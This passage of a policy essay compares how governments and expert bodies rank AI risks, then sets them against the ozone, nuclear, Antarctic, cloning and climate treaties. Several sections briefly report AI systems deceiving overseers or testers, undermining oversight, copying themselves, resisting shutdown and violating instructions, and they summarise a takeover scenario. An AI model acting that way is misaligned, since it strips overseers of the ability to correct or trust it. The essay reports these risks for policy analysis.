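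The evidence they found is much firmer for some risks than others. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks, but nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It is still unclear how far practical obstacles, such as getting the materials, would stop those novices. On loss of control, they judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas. They reviewed research from before December 2025, so that judgment is now a year old.

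Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the previous edition covered, to concentrate on risks from frontier AI. They recommended no policies, and they do not speak for the governments that supported the work.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, addresses the narrower question of what safety researchers should work on. Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and the British, Korean and Japanese government institutes. They agreed on priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them after release and making society more resilient. They also described models' growing tendency to undermine oversight as an early warning of loss of control.

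The contributors call the document a scientific consensus, not a policy document. They argue that competitors give up little by agreeing on research. Such agreement also commits them to little, since a researcher who puts the chance of losing control of AI at 1 percent and one who puts it at 30 percent can both want better tests for that risk.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between mainly Chinese and Western scientists that began in 2023, have gone further. In Beijing in March 2024, participants named five red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own or deceive its makers. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for red lines that countries could verify. The signatories spoke only for themselves, and they could agree on red lines without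 agreeing on how close AI systems are to crossing them.

The group with the widest membership is a UN panel of 40 scientists, including two from the United States and two from China. In its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026), the panel warned that AI capabilities were advancing faster than risk management, which could lead to catastrophic outcomes. It also saw growing evidence of AI agents violating instructions and found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems.

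The panel described its findings as a broad consensus, and no member had to endorse every point. The questions it could not answer with confidence included how far AI raises the risk of a deliberately created pandemic, what it will do to employment and whether existing governance works. The General Assembly had barred it from considering military AI.

These assessments are not fully independent, because several of the same people worked on them. Bengio chaired the safety report, co-chairs the UN panel, sat on the Singapore steering committee and is a convener of the International Dialogues. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University and Stuart Russell of Berkeley had roles in all of these except the UN panel. Political scientists would call this network an epistemic community, meaning experts across countries who share causal beliefs about a problem and advise their governments on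 it. Such a network can bring the same analysis to rival governments, but agreement among overlapping groups is not independent confirmation. A scientist's signature also does not commit any government.

The US vote against the UN's scientific panel on AI reveals little about how dangerous the administration thinks AI is, because its objection was about who should have authority over AI. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. China, Russia and America's European and Asian allies voted in favor. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, objected that the UN was exceeding its mandate and, as Newsday reported, that authoritarian regimes might influence such bodies.

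### What each government fears most

Official texts differ more in how they rank the stakes than in which stakes they list. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, puts American dominance first, but it also calls for testing frontier models for cyber and weapons risks and for research on controlling AI. Bessent's remark that China getting ahead is the "biggest risk" fits that ranking. Neither the plan nor the remark shows that American officials think loss of control is unlikely, since they may consider it serious and still fear losing the race more.

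Chinese rules give more weight to social stability. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) compares risk management in four jurisdictions and notes that China's 2023 measures on generative AI require its output to follow the Core Socialist Values. Providers must also avoid content that could disrupt the economic or social order. But a framework that China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued in 2025 goes beyond domestic concerns and also covers loss of human control.

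In November 2026, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) gave a more explicit ranking. It was a report for the World Internet Conference, an organization based in China, and most of its contributors were Chinese, with some from Europe and elsewhere. The report ranked crime and other misuse, threats to reliable information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing risks because they already do tangible harm. It placed loss of control among catastrophic and existential risks and said that the conditions that could trigger such risks "remain insufficiently understood".

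Qiao and colleagues ranked the danger low on urgency but still wanted precautions against it. For harms that might be widespread and irreversible, they recommended testing models before deployment and keeping the means to shut them down. Their report does not represent any country's official position.

The EU's AI Act sorts systems by how people use them, into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. The high tier includes medical diagnosis, biometric identification and critical infrastructure, and much of the concern is with safety and fundamental rights. The obligations on the most capable models, and the code with its four extreme risks, were added to this older structure. Even under a shared legal text, people can disagree about what is dangerous. Al-Maamari cites a study of more than 100 AI systems that classed 18 percent as high-risk and 42 percent as low-risk, but could not classify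 the remaining 40 percent.

For India and many poorer countries, being excluded from AI is one of the main dangers. In a foreword to the safety report by Bengio and colleagues, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw tied AI safety to inclusion and asked for fair access to computing power and data. The United Nations panel cited estimates that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent, which leaves 10 percent for all other countries.

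Concerns about being excluded from AI and about losing the lead in it are harder to reconcile than a difference in emphasis. If the United States shared its chips and models widely enough to end the exclusion, it might also give up some of the lead it is trying to protect, and better evidence about AI would not remove that conflict.

Military risk is the largest gap in the record. Qiao and colleagues chose to leave it out, and the UN panel's mandate excluded it. ThePrint reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at a February 2026 summit on military AI in Spain signed a list of 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. Neither the United States nor China signed. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found in its 2026 yearbook that many discussions of AI's effect on peace and security were still "exploratory".

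Nuclear weapons are the exception. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans must keep control over them. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposes extending this principle to other nuclear powers and other strategic weapons (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*). He warns against rushing into technical military cooperation because neither side will readily open its nuclear systems to the other.

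### Is AI a normal technology?

Many experts disagree about loss of control because they disagree about where AI is heading. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet. It distinguishes inventing new methods from building useful products and from getting organizations to adopt them. Adoption is slow because organizations have to change how they work, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest effects to take decades. That would leave time to keep AI under control by fairly ordinary means, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. They would rather make society resilient than restrict who can have powerful AI, partly because restrictions concentrate power.

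*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, presents the rival view. In it, AI takes over AI research, each generation speeds up the next, and superintelligence arrives within months. In one of the two endings, the AI systems kill nearly everyone. The main disagreement is whether AI that does AI research would escape the delays that slowed earlier technologies or still be held back by slow experiments, scarce computing power and cautious institutions.

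A government's answer determines whether it thinks the dangerous part of the race is close. An official persuaded by Narayanan and Kapoor would probably put the chance of catastrophe in the next few years below the threshold in the worked example, while one persuaded by Kokotajlo would put it above.

In November 2025, members of the two groups published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning roughly AI that matches people at everything. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. They wrote that AI should not control critical systems, because nobody had worked out how to make it reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. They supported transparency, audits and more government capacity to follow the industry, and they thought that a secret, self-accelerating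 burst of AI research would be bad. They did not settle how likely strong AGI is or when it would come.

People from both camps also worked on the 2026 safety report. Kapoor was in its writing group, Narayanan was a senior adviser and Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, was an informal reviewer. The camps disagree most about the pace of progress to 2030. Bengio and colleagues presented four scenarios for it, developed by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), ranging from stagnation to a dramatic acceleration.

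Both groups in this dispute are mostly American, so it does not divide rival governments. Lu Chuanying, writing in the volume by Xiao and colleagues, describes a similar argument over whether engineers can reach AGI by building ever larger models or will need a new understanding of intelligence. He says both positions have considerable support and cites the disagreement between Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, neither of whom is Chinese. Washington and Beijing could each find respected scientists at home to support either a high or a low estimate.

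### What surveys of experts add

Surveys come closest to measuring beliefs about probability. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) described a study in which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to estimate the chances of five levels of harm, from minor to catastrophic, for 24 categories of risk. For five categories, the specialists put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10 percent, even if governments and companies adopted pragmatic safeguards over the next five years (University of Queensland, 2026). Neil Thompson, who directs the MIT group, said that the nuclear and aviation industries would treat such risks as intolerable.

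People who agree to spend time ranking AI risks may be more worried than their colleagues. The headline figure also pools all 37 countries, so there could be a large gap between American and Chinese respondents or none at all.

Other surveys suggest that AI researchers disagree widely. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 of them about the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something comparably bad. The median answer was 5 percent, but more than a third of respondents gave at least 10 percent.

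An older survey by Grace and others compared countries, but on when researchers expected advanced AI rather than on its risks. In 2016, researchers whose first degrees were from China gave a median of 28 years until machines could outperform people at every task, compared with 76 years for those with first degrees from the United States. The respondents had all published at two leading international conferences, and they answered long before ChatGPT, so the figures don't show what researchers think now. They are evidence against the idea that Chinese researchers have always seen AGI as a distant American preoccupation.

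Xiao Qian, a deputy director at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, offers more recent but less systematic evidence. She reports from her own experience of unofficial talks that many experts on both sides have similar concerns, and she singles out cyberattacks and biological misuse. The people who join such talks are presumably among the most willing to find common ground.

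### When the same word means different things

Governments can also seem to agree or disagree because of the words they use. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An American who proposes talks on AI safety may mean accidents and runaway systems, while a Chinese official may think the proposal also covers political stability and protection from foreign interference.

Tsinghua's center and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have worked on this problem in their dialogue on AI and international security. In this "track two" dialogue, scholars and former officials talk without committing their governments. They have held 14 rounds since October 2019, and each side has published three reports on AI terminology. Xiao and colleagues say the work has deepened mutual understanding of key issues.

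Even documents written in English define key terms differently, which shows the need for shared definitions. In the safety report by Bengio and colleagues, "systemic risk" means harm from the widespread use of AI across society, such as lost jobs, while in the EU's AI Act it means large-scale harm from the most capable models. Two delegates could therefore endorse "action on systemic risk" and have different plans in mind. Definitions of "frontier AI" also vary. Qiao and colleagues define it by capability alone, while several of the frameworks that Waslekar's team favors also consider the computing power used in training.

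Such differences would matter most in an emergency. Qiao and colleagues define an AI incident as an event that causes consequences such as injury, disruption or loss. The commentary republished by GCSP proposes also counting deception that bypasses safety measures. If a model deceived its testers and the developer caught it before anyone was harmed, a government using the broader definition might expect a warning that a government using the narrower one saw no reason to send.

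A glossary can show the two sides whether they disagree about the facts or only about the meaning of a word, though it cannot make them want the same thing. Sometimes it will also show that they had not agreed when they thought they had.

### Which agreements go beyond the name

The table is a judgment based on the texts, assessments and surveys above. "Agreed" means that most of the governments and expert groups discussed here take a similar view.

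| Risk | What the danger is | How probable it is | How urgent it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks using AI | Agreed | Agreed that they are happening; open for a catastrophic attack | Agreed |
| Biological and chemical misuse | Agreed | Open | Largely agreed |
| Mass manipulation | Agreed in name only | Open | Agreed only in general terms |
| Loss of control | Agreed in outline | Disputed | Disputed |
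| Military AI | Agreed for control of nuclear weapons; otherwise disputed | Open | Disputed |
| Exclusion from AI, or losing the lead | Not shared | Not comparable | Depends on the country |

Agreement is closest to complete on cyberattacks, because they already happen and governments on every side are victims. There is little evidence about how likely biological misuse is, but governments can still agree to act early, since hardly any of them would gain from a terrorist having a new pathogen.

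The United Nations panel and Chinese regulators both worry about manipulation, but they differ on who is manipulating whom. The panel worries about damage to democratic debate and cites evidence that state control of the media can shape what AI models say. Chinese regulators worry about content that disturbs the social order. One government would see a chatbot that criticized the Communist Party as a danger and another would see it as free speech, so a joint promise to prevent manipulation could oblige them to do opposite things.

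Scientists now describe loss of control in fairly consistent terms. Chinese, European and American scientists all mention systems that deceive their overseers, copy themselves or resist being shut down. But they have no common estimate of how likely this is to become irreversible, or when, and in the race model that estimate matters more than the description.

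## Did earlier treaties wait for agreement on the stakes?

Governments have often negotiated over a danger while experts were still arguing about its size. The Future of Life Institute argues that countries have built regimes for emerging technologies many times and can do so again. Five cases show in more detail what governments had agreed on when they signed a treaty or failed to sign one: the ozone layer, nuclear weapons, Antarctica, human cloning and the climate.

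If even one of these treaties imposed real limits while its parties disagreed about the danger, then states don't always need to agree on the stakes before they cooperate. Likewise, if the parties to such a treaty wanted different futures, then states don't always need a shared vision first.

### Ozone: binding cuts before proof

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are man-made chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone in a chain reaction. Because the ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, a thinner layer would mean more skin cancer.

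The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but the European Community thought the evidence was too speculative to justify the cost. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, told a Senate committee in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that the Community had relied largely on data from a few chemical companies. His team once found an official Community instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. Many other governments were indifferent, and an Indian diplomat told him the issue was a "rich man's problem".

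| Date | Diplomacy | Science |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | None | Molina and Rowland publish their hypothesis |
| March 1985 | Vienna Convention: cooperation and research, but no cuts | The hypothesis is still unproven |
| May 1985 | None | British scientists report that springtime ozone over Antarctica has fallen by about 40 percent |
| 1986 | Serious talks on cuts begin in December | A large international assessment predicts big losses if CFC use keeps growing |
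| September 1987 | Montreal Protocol: CFCs to be halved by 1998 | An expedition is still taking measurements in Antarctica |
| About two weeks later | None | First results show high chlorine and the worst seasonal loss so far |
| March 1988 | Ratification is under way | The Ozone Trends Panel confirms that CFCs are to blame and finds losses over the northern hemisphere |
| 1990 | Governments agree in London to end CFC use by 2000 | Evidence of damage keeps growing |

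The Vienna Convention was a framework convention, which set an aim and procedures but left the duties for later. The Montreal Protocol imposed costly duties, and governments signed it before they had proof. Benedick recalled that thirty years of measurements had found no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, and that the computer models gave different and sometimes contradictory predictions each time scientists refined them. Most scientists regarded the hole over Antarctica as an anomaly, since the models had not predicted it and it might have had natural causes. American and Japanese satellites had missed it because their computers rejected such low readings as errors.

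Some accounts reverse this order. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein lists the Ozone Trends Panel among the findings that prepared the way for the talks, although the panel reported six months after the signing. He also writes that the discovery of the ozone hole transformed the politics of the negotiations. That claim fits Benedick's account better, because a hole the size of the United States could alarm voters and ministers before anyone had explained it. Pielke, in *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges*, also disputes the story that research progressed steadily to a consensus, which then produced the policy.

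Yet Benedick calls an accepted common body of data and analysis "the prerequisite for a political solution". About 150 scientists from several countries had spent more than a year on the 1986 assessment, and in 1987 the United Nations Environment Programme brought modelers together to compare what different cuts would achieve. So the negotiators shared an account of what scientists knew and how unsure they were, but not a confident forecast. The ozone case is therefore consistent with a modest version of the stakes-first answer, in which states need only share a description of the uncertainty.

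States had less trouble agreeing on the desired future, because nobody wanted a thinner ozone layer and protecting it would not change the balance of power. They disagreed more about the treaty's commercial effects. European officials suspected that American companies had secretly developed substitutes for CFCs and wanted a treaty that would help sell them.

After the protocol took effect, independent expert panels periodically reviewed the evidence and governments tightened the rules. The list of controlled chemicals grew from 8 to more than 90. According to Sunstein, global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95 percent within two decades, and scientists expected the ozone layer to recover fully in the 2060s.

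### Experts, framing or self-interest?

In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) drew on more than 35 interviews and on American and UN files to argue that an epistemic community led governments to act on an unproven theory. Its members gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. Besides persuading policymakers and manufacturers, they gained control of some of the channels through which decisions passed. Most importantly, they influenced the United States and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, and the decisions of both then changed the choices open to everyone else.

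On this account, the experts convinced the most important government, and others adjusted to its policy. This required much less than worldwide agreement on the stakes.

However, members of an epistemic community, as Haas defines it, share values, standards for judging evidence and a policy project, as well as a theory of what causes what. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a list based on Haas's work, includes Benedick and his superior at the State Department, John Negroponte, alongside Molina and Rowland. If the negotiators belonged to the community, it is hard to tell how far scientists influenced the American government and how far officials used the scientists to support a policy they already wanted.

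Karen Litfin raised a deeper objection in her 1994 book *Ozone Discourses*. *Science backs the politically correct*, a review on India Environment Portal, summarizes her view that focusing on experts gives only a partial picture because knowledge and power shape each other. To Litfin, it mattered which interpretation of the evidence prevailed, since the same uncertain models could support either waiting for proof or acting before the damage became irreversible. American officials promoted the precautionary reading by stressing that CFCs stay in the atmosphere and would keep destroying ozone many decades after they were emitted. The ozone hole made that reading more persuasive, even though the negotiators had no agreed explanation for the hole.

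Sunstein's explanation relies on costs and benefits instead. The table gives the US Environmental Protection Agency's estimates for the United States, which he reproduces.

| Billions of 1985 dollars | Montreal Protocol | United States acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 |

On these figures, the United States would gain by cutting CFCs whatever other countries did. In the worked example, restraint did not have that advantage at any level of danger. Sunstein concludes that ozone was not a prisoner's dilemma, at least for the United States and other countries in its position. A treaty was still worth having, because American cuts alone would only postpone the damage. The agency expected the ozone layer to shrink 50 percent by 2100 without controls, 49 percent if only the United States acted and 1.2 percent under the protocol.

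The calculation was less favorable elsewhere. Britain earned a good deal of foreign exchange from CFC exports, and the European Community wanted a freeze when the United States wanted a 95 percent cut. They compromised on a 50 percent cut. Developing countries received a ten-year delay and a promise of financial help, while trade restrictions made it costly to stay out of the treaty. Governments therefore did not need to value the stakes equally, because the treaty could change what each stood to gain.

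Sunstein reports that a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers settled a dispute within the Reagan administration in 1987. But Haas cites a State Department paper from November 1986 that had already set out American principles for a protocol, so the study better explains why the White House kept its position than why it adopted it. The benefits in the table also depend on the disputed science, because they come mostly from preventing more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165, an estimate that assumes CFCs destroy ozone. Haas and Sunstein therefore disagree less than they seem to. The belief that CFCs were dangerous came from scientists, and low costs made it easy to act on. Litfin's objection helps explain why the American and British governments drew different conclusions from much the same evidence.

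### Two attempts to control nuclear weapons

The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 showed what an atomic bomb could do. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, told its members that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). His plan would have created an international authority to own or control every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mines onward. The authority would have had wide powers of inspection, and no permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the system was working.

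The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks before discussing controls. The online essay *you need to know about the baruch plan* describes the American offer, from Moscow's side, as accepting intrusive inspections in return for a promise. In December 1946 the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not proceed without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and the commission dissolved in 1952.

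In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the years 1944 to 1951 for lessons about governing powerful technologies. They found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when there is an existential danger, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". A government may endorse a scheme because it looks good to the public, or because it expects the other side to refuse and take the blame.

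The two governments agreed on how destructive the bomb was but disagreed about who would have it during the transition, and whether an authority with a pro-American majority should control part of Soviet industry. They also judged the American lead differently. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, expected the Soviet Union to need up to 20 years to catch up, but it needed four. An American who believed Groves had little reason to offer better terms. Agreement about the physical danger was therefore not enough without agreement about power, both during the transition and afterward.

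The test ban of 1963 required much less. By the late 1950s, people around the world worried about radioactive fallout from nuclear tests. Scientists agreed that fallout spread across borders, but argued over how many people small doses would harm. Governments argued mainly about cheating. Instruments could detect explosions in the atmosphere from a distance, but it was hard to tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The United States and Britain wanted inspections on Soviet territory to settle doubtful cases. In early 1963 the Soviet Union would accept no more than three a year, while the United States asked for seven.

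The two sides never resolved that dispute. In the summer of 1963 they left underground tests out, and American, British and Soviet negotiators finished a treaty in Moscow in less than two weeks. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect cheating without entering the other's territory, so neither had to trust the other. They still wanted very different futures for the world, but the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had made them both fear nuclear war.

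A narrow agreement can leave the larger competition almost unchanged. The ban ended most fallout but did not stop the arms race. Testing moved underground, where states eventually carried out about three-quarters of all nuclear tests. France and China did not sign and later tested in the atmosphere.

### How arms control ideas spread

No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so leaders had to rely on theories about how one might begin. Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that an American epistemic community developed the theories that mattered, and that these theories later became the basis for talks with the Soviet Union. The community included physicists who had advised the government since the Second World War, and economists and mathematicians at the research organization RAND.

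Their central idea was that enemies could share an interest in making war less likely without ending their rivalry. If each side could still retaliate after an attack, neither would gain by striking first. A defense against missiles could therefore be dangerous, because it might tempt its owner to strike or frighten the other side into doing so. Adler notes that even most senior American officers found such theories "quite odd", because they seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not even aim at Soviet forces.

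The idea reached Moscow partly through scientists. Frank von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics* (1989) describes quiet talks between American and Soviet scientists that began in 1957 with the first Pugwash conference, a meeting of scientists concerned about nuclear weapons. In 1964 the Americans argued in such talks that missile defenses would not work against a determined adversary. Three years later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still told President Johnson that defending one's people was moral. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited these defenses. Adler treats the treaty as the point when the American theory became a shared practice.

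His explanation is plausible, but others also fit the facts. Missile defenses were expensive and worked poorly, and Soviet leaders may have wanted to stop an American program they expected to be better than their own. Adler also found that the community consisted of several factions, united more by their opponents than by a single doctrine. In *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, Gabbott quotes the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who offers Pugwash as a precedent for AI because scientists kept talking when trust between governments "seemed very far away". The precedent shows that experts can keep talking through hostile periods. It is weaker evidence that their talks cause treaties, and here the shared view took about 15 years to produce one.

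The test ban came nine years before the 1972 treaty, so Moscow did not need to accept the whole American theory before cooperating. If Adler is right, the theory mattered more for the later agreement, which required each side to believe that leaving itself open to attack would make it safer.

### Antarctica and the claims nobody gave up

Seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica by the 1950s, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlapped. In 1952 an Argentine party fired a machine gun over the heads of British personnel landing at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union recognized none of the claims but reserved the right to make their own. Scientists from 12 countries worked together on the continent during the International Geophysical Year of 1957 and 1958. Their governments wanted the research to continue and did not want the Cold War to spread there.

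Twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959 without deciding who owned any part of Antarctica. Article IV made this possible. A country that joins does not give up its claim or the basis for one, nor does it recognize anyone else's. Nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one.

The last part makes the arrangement work. Without it, Britain would have had to treat each new Argentine hut as a threat, because the hut might later count as evidence of ownership. It also lets British and American officials welcome an American research station without having to agree on whether the land is British or belongs to nobody.

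This allowed the parties to agree on strict rules. They banned military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions, and gave observers the right to inspect any station at any time. Soviet leaders accepted these inspections in Antarctica while refusing to let more than a handful of inspectors into their own country. In 1991 the parties added a ban on mining, and the claims remain unresolved.

The Antarctic Treaty is good evidence against the strong version of the view that states need a shared vision before they can cooperate. The parties disagreed about who should hold power over a continent, which is part of any desired future, and cooperated anyway. But they did agree on a smaller vision, of a continent open to science and closed to war. They also had little to lose by setting aside territorial claims, because nobody was earning much from Antarctic land or knew of minerals there worth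 extracting. Claims to an oil field in production would have been much harder to set aside.

### A cloning ban that almost everyone wanted

In August 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations to negotiate a treaty against human reproductive cloning, which means creating a child genetically almost identical to an existing person. Scottish scientists had announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, four years earlier, and a few doctors were saying they would try to clone people. Cloned animals often died early or had serious defects. No government defended reproductive cloning, so states agreed both that it was dangerous and that it should be banned. By the stakes-first answer, the treaty should have been easy to negotiate.

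The difficulty was that the first steps of reproductive cloning are also used in research. A scientist puts the nucleus of a body cell into an egg whose nucleus has been removed, and the egg begins to develop into an embryo. To make a child, a doctor would have to place that embryo in a womb. Researchers instead wanted to take stem cells from the embryo, which destroys it, in the hope of treating diseases such as diabetes.

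Costa Rica, the United States and many mainly Catholic countries wanted to ban cloning for both reproduction and research. They objected to creating human embryos to destroy them, and they feared that a ban on reproductive cloning alone would appear to approve the research. They also argued that a narrow ban would be hard to enforce, because once laboratories had stocks of cloned embryos, someone could secretly implant one. Belgium, Britain, China and others permitted such research or wanted to keep the option, so they would accept only the narrow ban, and each group preferred having no treaty to accepting the other's.

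In November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone discussion of a cloning treaty for two years, which the Assembly later shortened to one. The attempt to write a treaty ended in 2004, and in March 2005 the Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It called on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity". Opponents of research cloning read this as a complete ban, while Britain and others said it would not change their policy. Many countries have since banned reproductive cloning, but there is still no worldwide treaty.

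The dispute over research was about the moral status of an embryo, so more evidence would not have helped. The two groups also could not easily leave the disputed matter out, as the parties had done in Antarctica. Setting a disagreement aside works only if both sides regard silence as neutral, and Costa Rica and its allies did not regard a treaty that omitted research cloning as neutral.

### Climate change and the price of agreement

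Climate scientists reached a wider and better-documented agreement than the ozone scientists had in 1987. In the summer of that year, Benedick recommended an intergovernmental body to assess climate science. Some Reagan administration officials who usually opposed environmental measures liked the idea because they expected it to give governments more control over the science. Governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988. In 1995 it found a discernible human influence on the climate, and by 2021 it was calling human responsibility for warming unequivocal.

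In 1992 governments signed a convention to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, but it set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits only for industrialized countries. The United States never ratified it, and some countries that did missed their targets. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target, with no penalty for missing it. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now about two-thirds higher than in 1990.

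Sunstein compares the ozone and climate negotiations, in which the United States and Europe switched positions. The United States led on ozone while Europe wanted to wait, but on climate Europe pressed for cuts while the United States resisted. This reversal can be explained by the expected cost of each treaty rather than by a general attachment to the environment or to treaties. Prominent studies at the time suggested that Kyoto would cost the United States far more than the country would gain, even if every other party complied. Sunstein does not endorse those figures and thinks a better-designed treaty would benefit the world. His argument depends only on Republican and Democratic officials having believed that Kyoto was a bad bargain.

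In a reply, Magraw (2008), then president of the Center for International Environmental Law, objected that cost-benefit analysis cannot be meaningfully applied to climate change. He added that a much broader range of activities causes it, which helps to explain the difference in cost. A few large companies made most CFCs and could sell replacements, while greenhouse gases come from power stations, transport, farms and forests in every country. Judging by the laboratory games, another obstacle is that nobody can name an exact level of emissions at which catastrophe begins.

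A supporter of the stakes-first answer might say that governments agreed only on the physics. They still disagreed about how much warming would harm each country and how much weight to give to people not yet born, which are both part of the stakes. This is a fair reply, but if every failure is taken as proof that the agreement was not deep enough, no failure can count against the theory. Climate is more naturally seen as a case in which scientific agreement was wide, but acting on it was expensive and each government could hope that others would pay.

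### What the five cases can and cannot show

The table sets the cases side by side. Its judgments are about the time when governments signed or gave up.

| Case | Agreed on the danger? | Agreed on the desired future? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, 1987 | On the range of possibilities | On the ozone layer, but not on who should pay | Binding cuts, soon much deeper |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Mostly | No | No treaty |
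| Test ban, 1963 | In part | No | A ban limited to detectable tests |
| Antarctica, 1959 | On the danger of military rivalry | On peaceful use, but not on ownership | A treaty with full inspection |
| Cloning, 2005 | Yes, for reproductive cloning | No, for research | A non-binding declaration |
| Climate, since 1992 | Increasingly | Only in general terms | Treaties with modest or voluntary limits |

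States have sometimes cooperated without first agreeing on the stakes or on the future they wanted. Governments accepted expensive cuts in CFCs before anyone had confirmed the theory behind them, and the United States and the Soviet Union made two treaties while each hoped that the other's political system would disappear. Shared alarm was not enough to secure cooperation in the cases of the Baruch Plan, the cloning talks and Kyoto.

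These five cases cannot show whether agreement on the stakes makes cooperation more likely. Scholars study them because they are instructive, so they are not a fair sample of the dangers governments have faced. They also leave out every danger about which governments disagreed so completely that they never began to negotiate. If there are many of those, the five cases make agreement look less important than it is. The cases also differ from one another in several ways at once. In the ozone case, governments had a shared assessment, but they also had cheap substitutes and a powerful leader, so the effect of the shared assessment is impossible to isolate.

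In *Analyzing International Environmental Regimes* (2006), Helmut Breitmeier, Oran Young and Michael Zürn compared 23 environmental regimes, using a database in which specialists had coded the same features of each. They found that states do not need a well-established understanding of a problem to form a regime. Understanding often improved afterward, partly because the regimes organized monitoring and research. The ozone treaties fit this pattern. But the database contains only regimes that governments created, so it cannot show how often a lack of shared knowledge prevented one. All 23 also concern the environment, where states seldom fear that a treaty will let a rival dominate them.

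### How AI differs

Private companies make frontier AI, as they did CFCs. In *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, Falkner (2005) argues that companies were unusually central to the ozone issue because it could be addressed with technology. DuPont could support controls because CFCs were not especially profitable and it expected to sell the replacements. It also wanted as many countries as possible to join, so that production would not move to those outside the treaty. AI developers might want rules that apply in many countries for the same reason. But the most capable models are their main product, and there may be no safer substitute that sells equally well.

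AI also moves faster than ozone depletion did. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's paper and the first international cuts, and the damage built up slowly enough for governments to tighten the rules as evidence arrived. Developers now release new frontier models several times a year. This speed also makes the Antarctic solution less effective for AI. Article IV can preserve each country's legal position for decades because nothing that happens in Antarctica affects it, but no clause can stop a developer's lead from growing while governments postpone the question of power.

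Governments may have to make decisions about AI before any event demonstrates the danger as clearly as Hiroshima or the ozone hole did. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* notes that the whole world had seen the effects of nuclear weapons before anyone tried to control them. The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can sometimes act on a forecast, though in that case acting was cheap.

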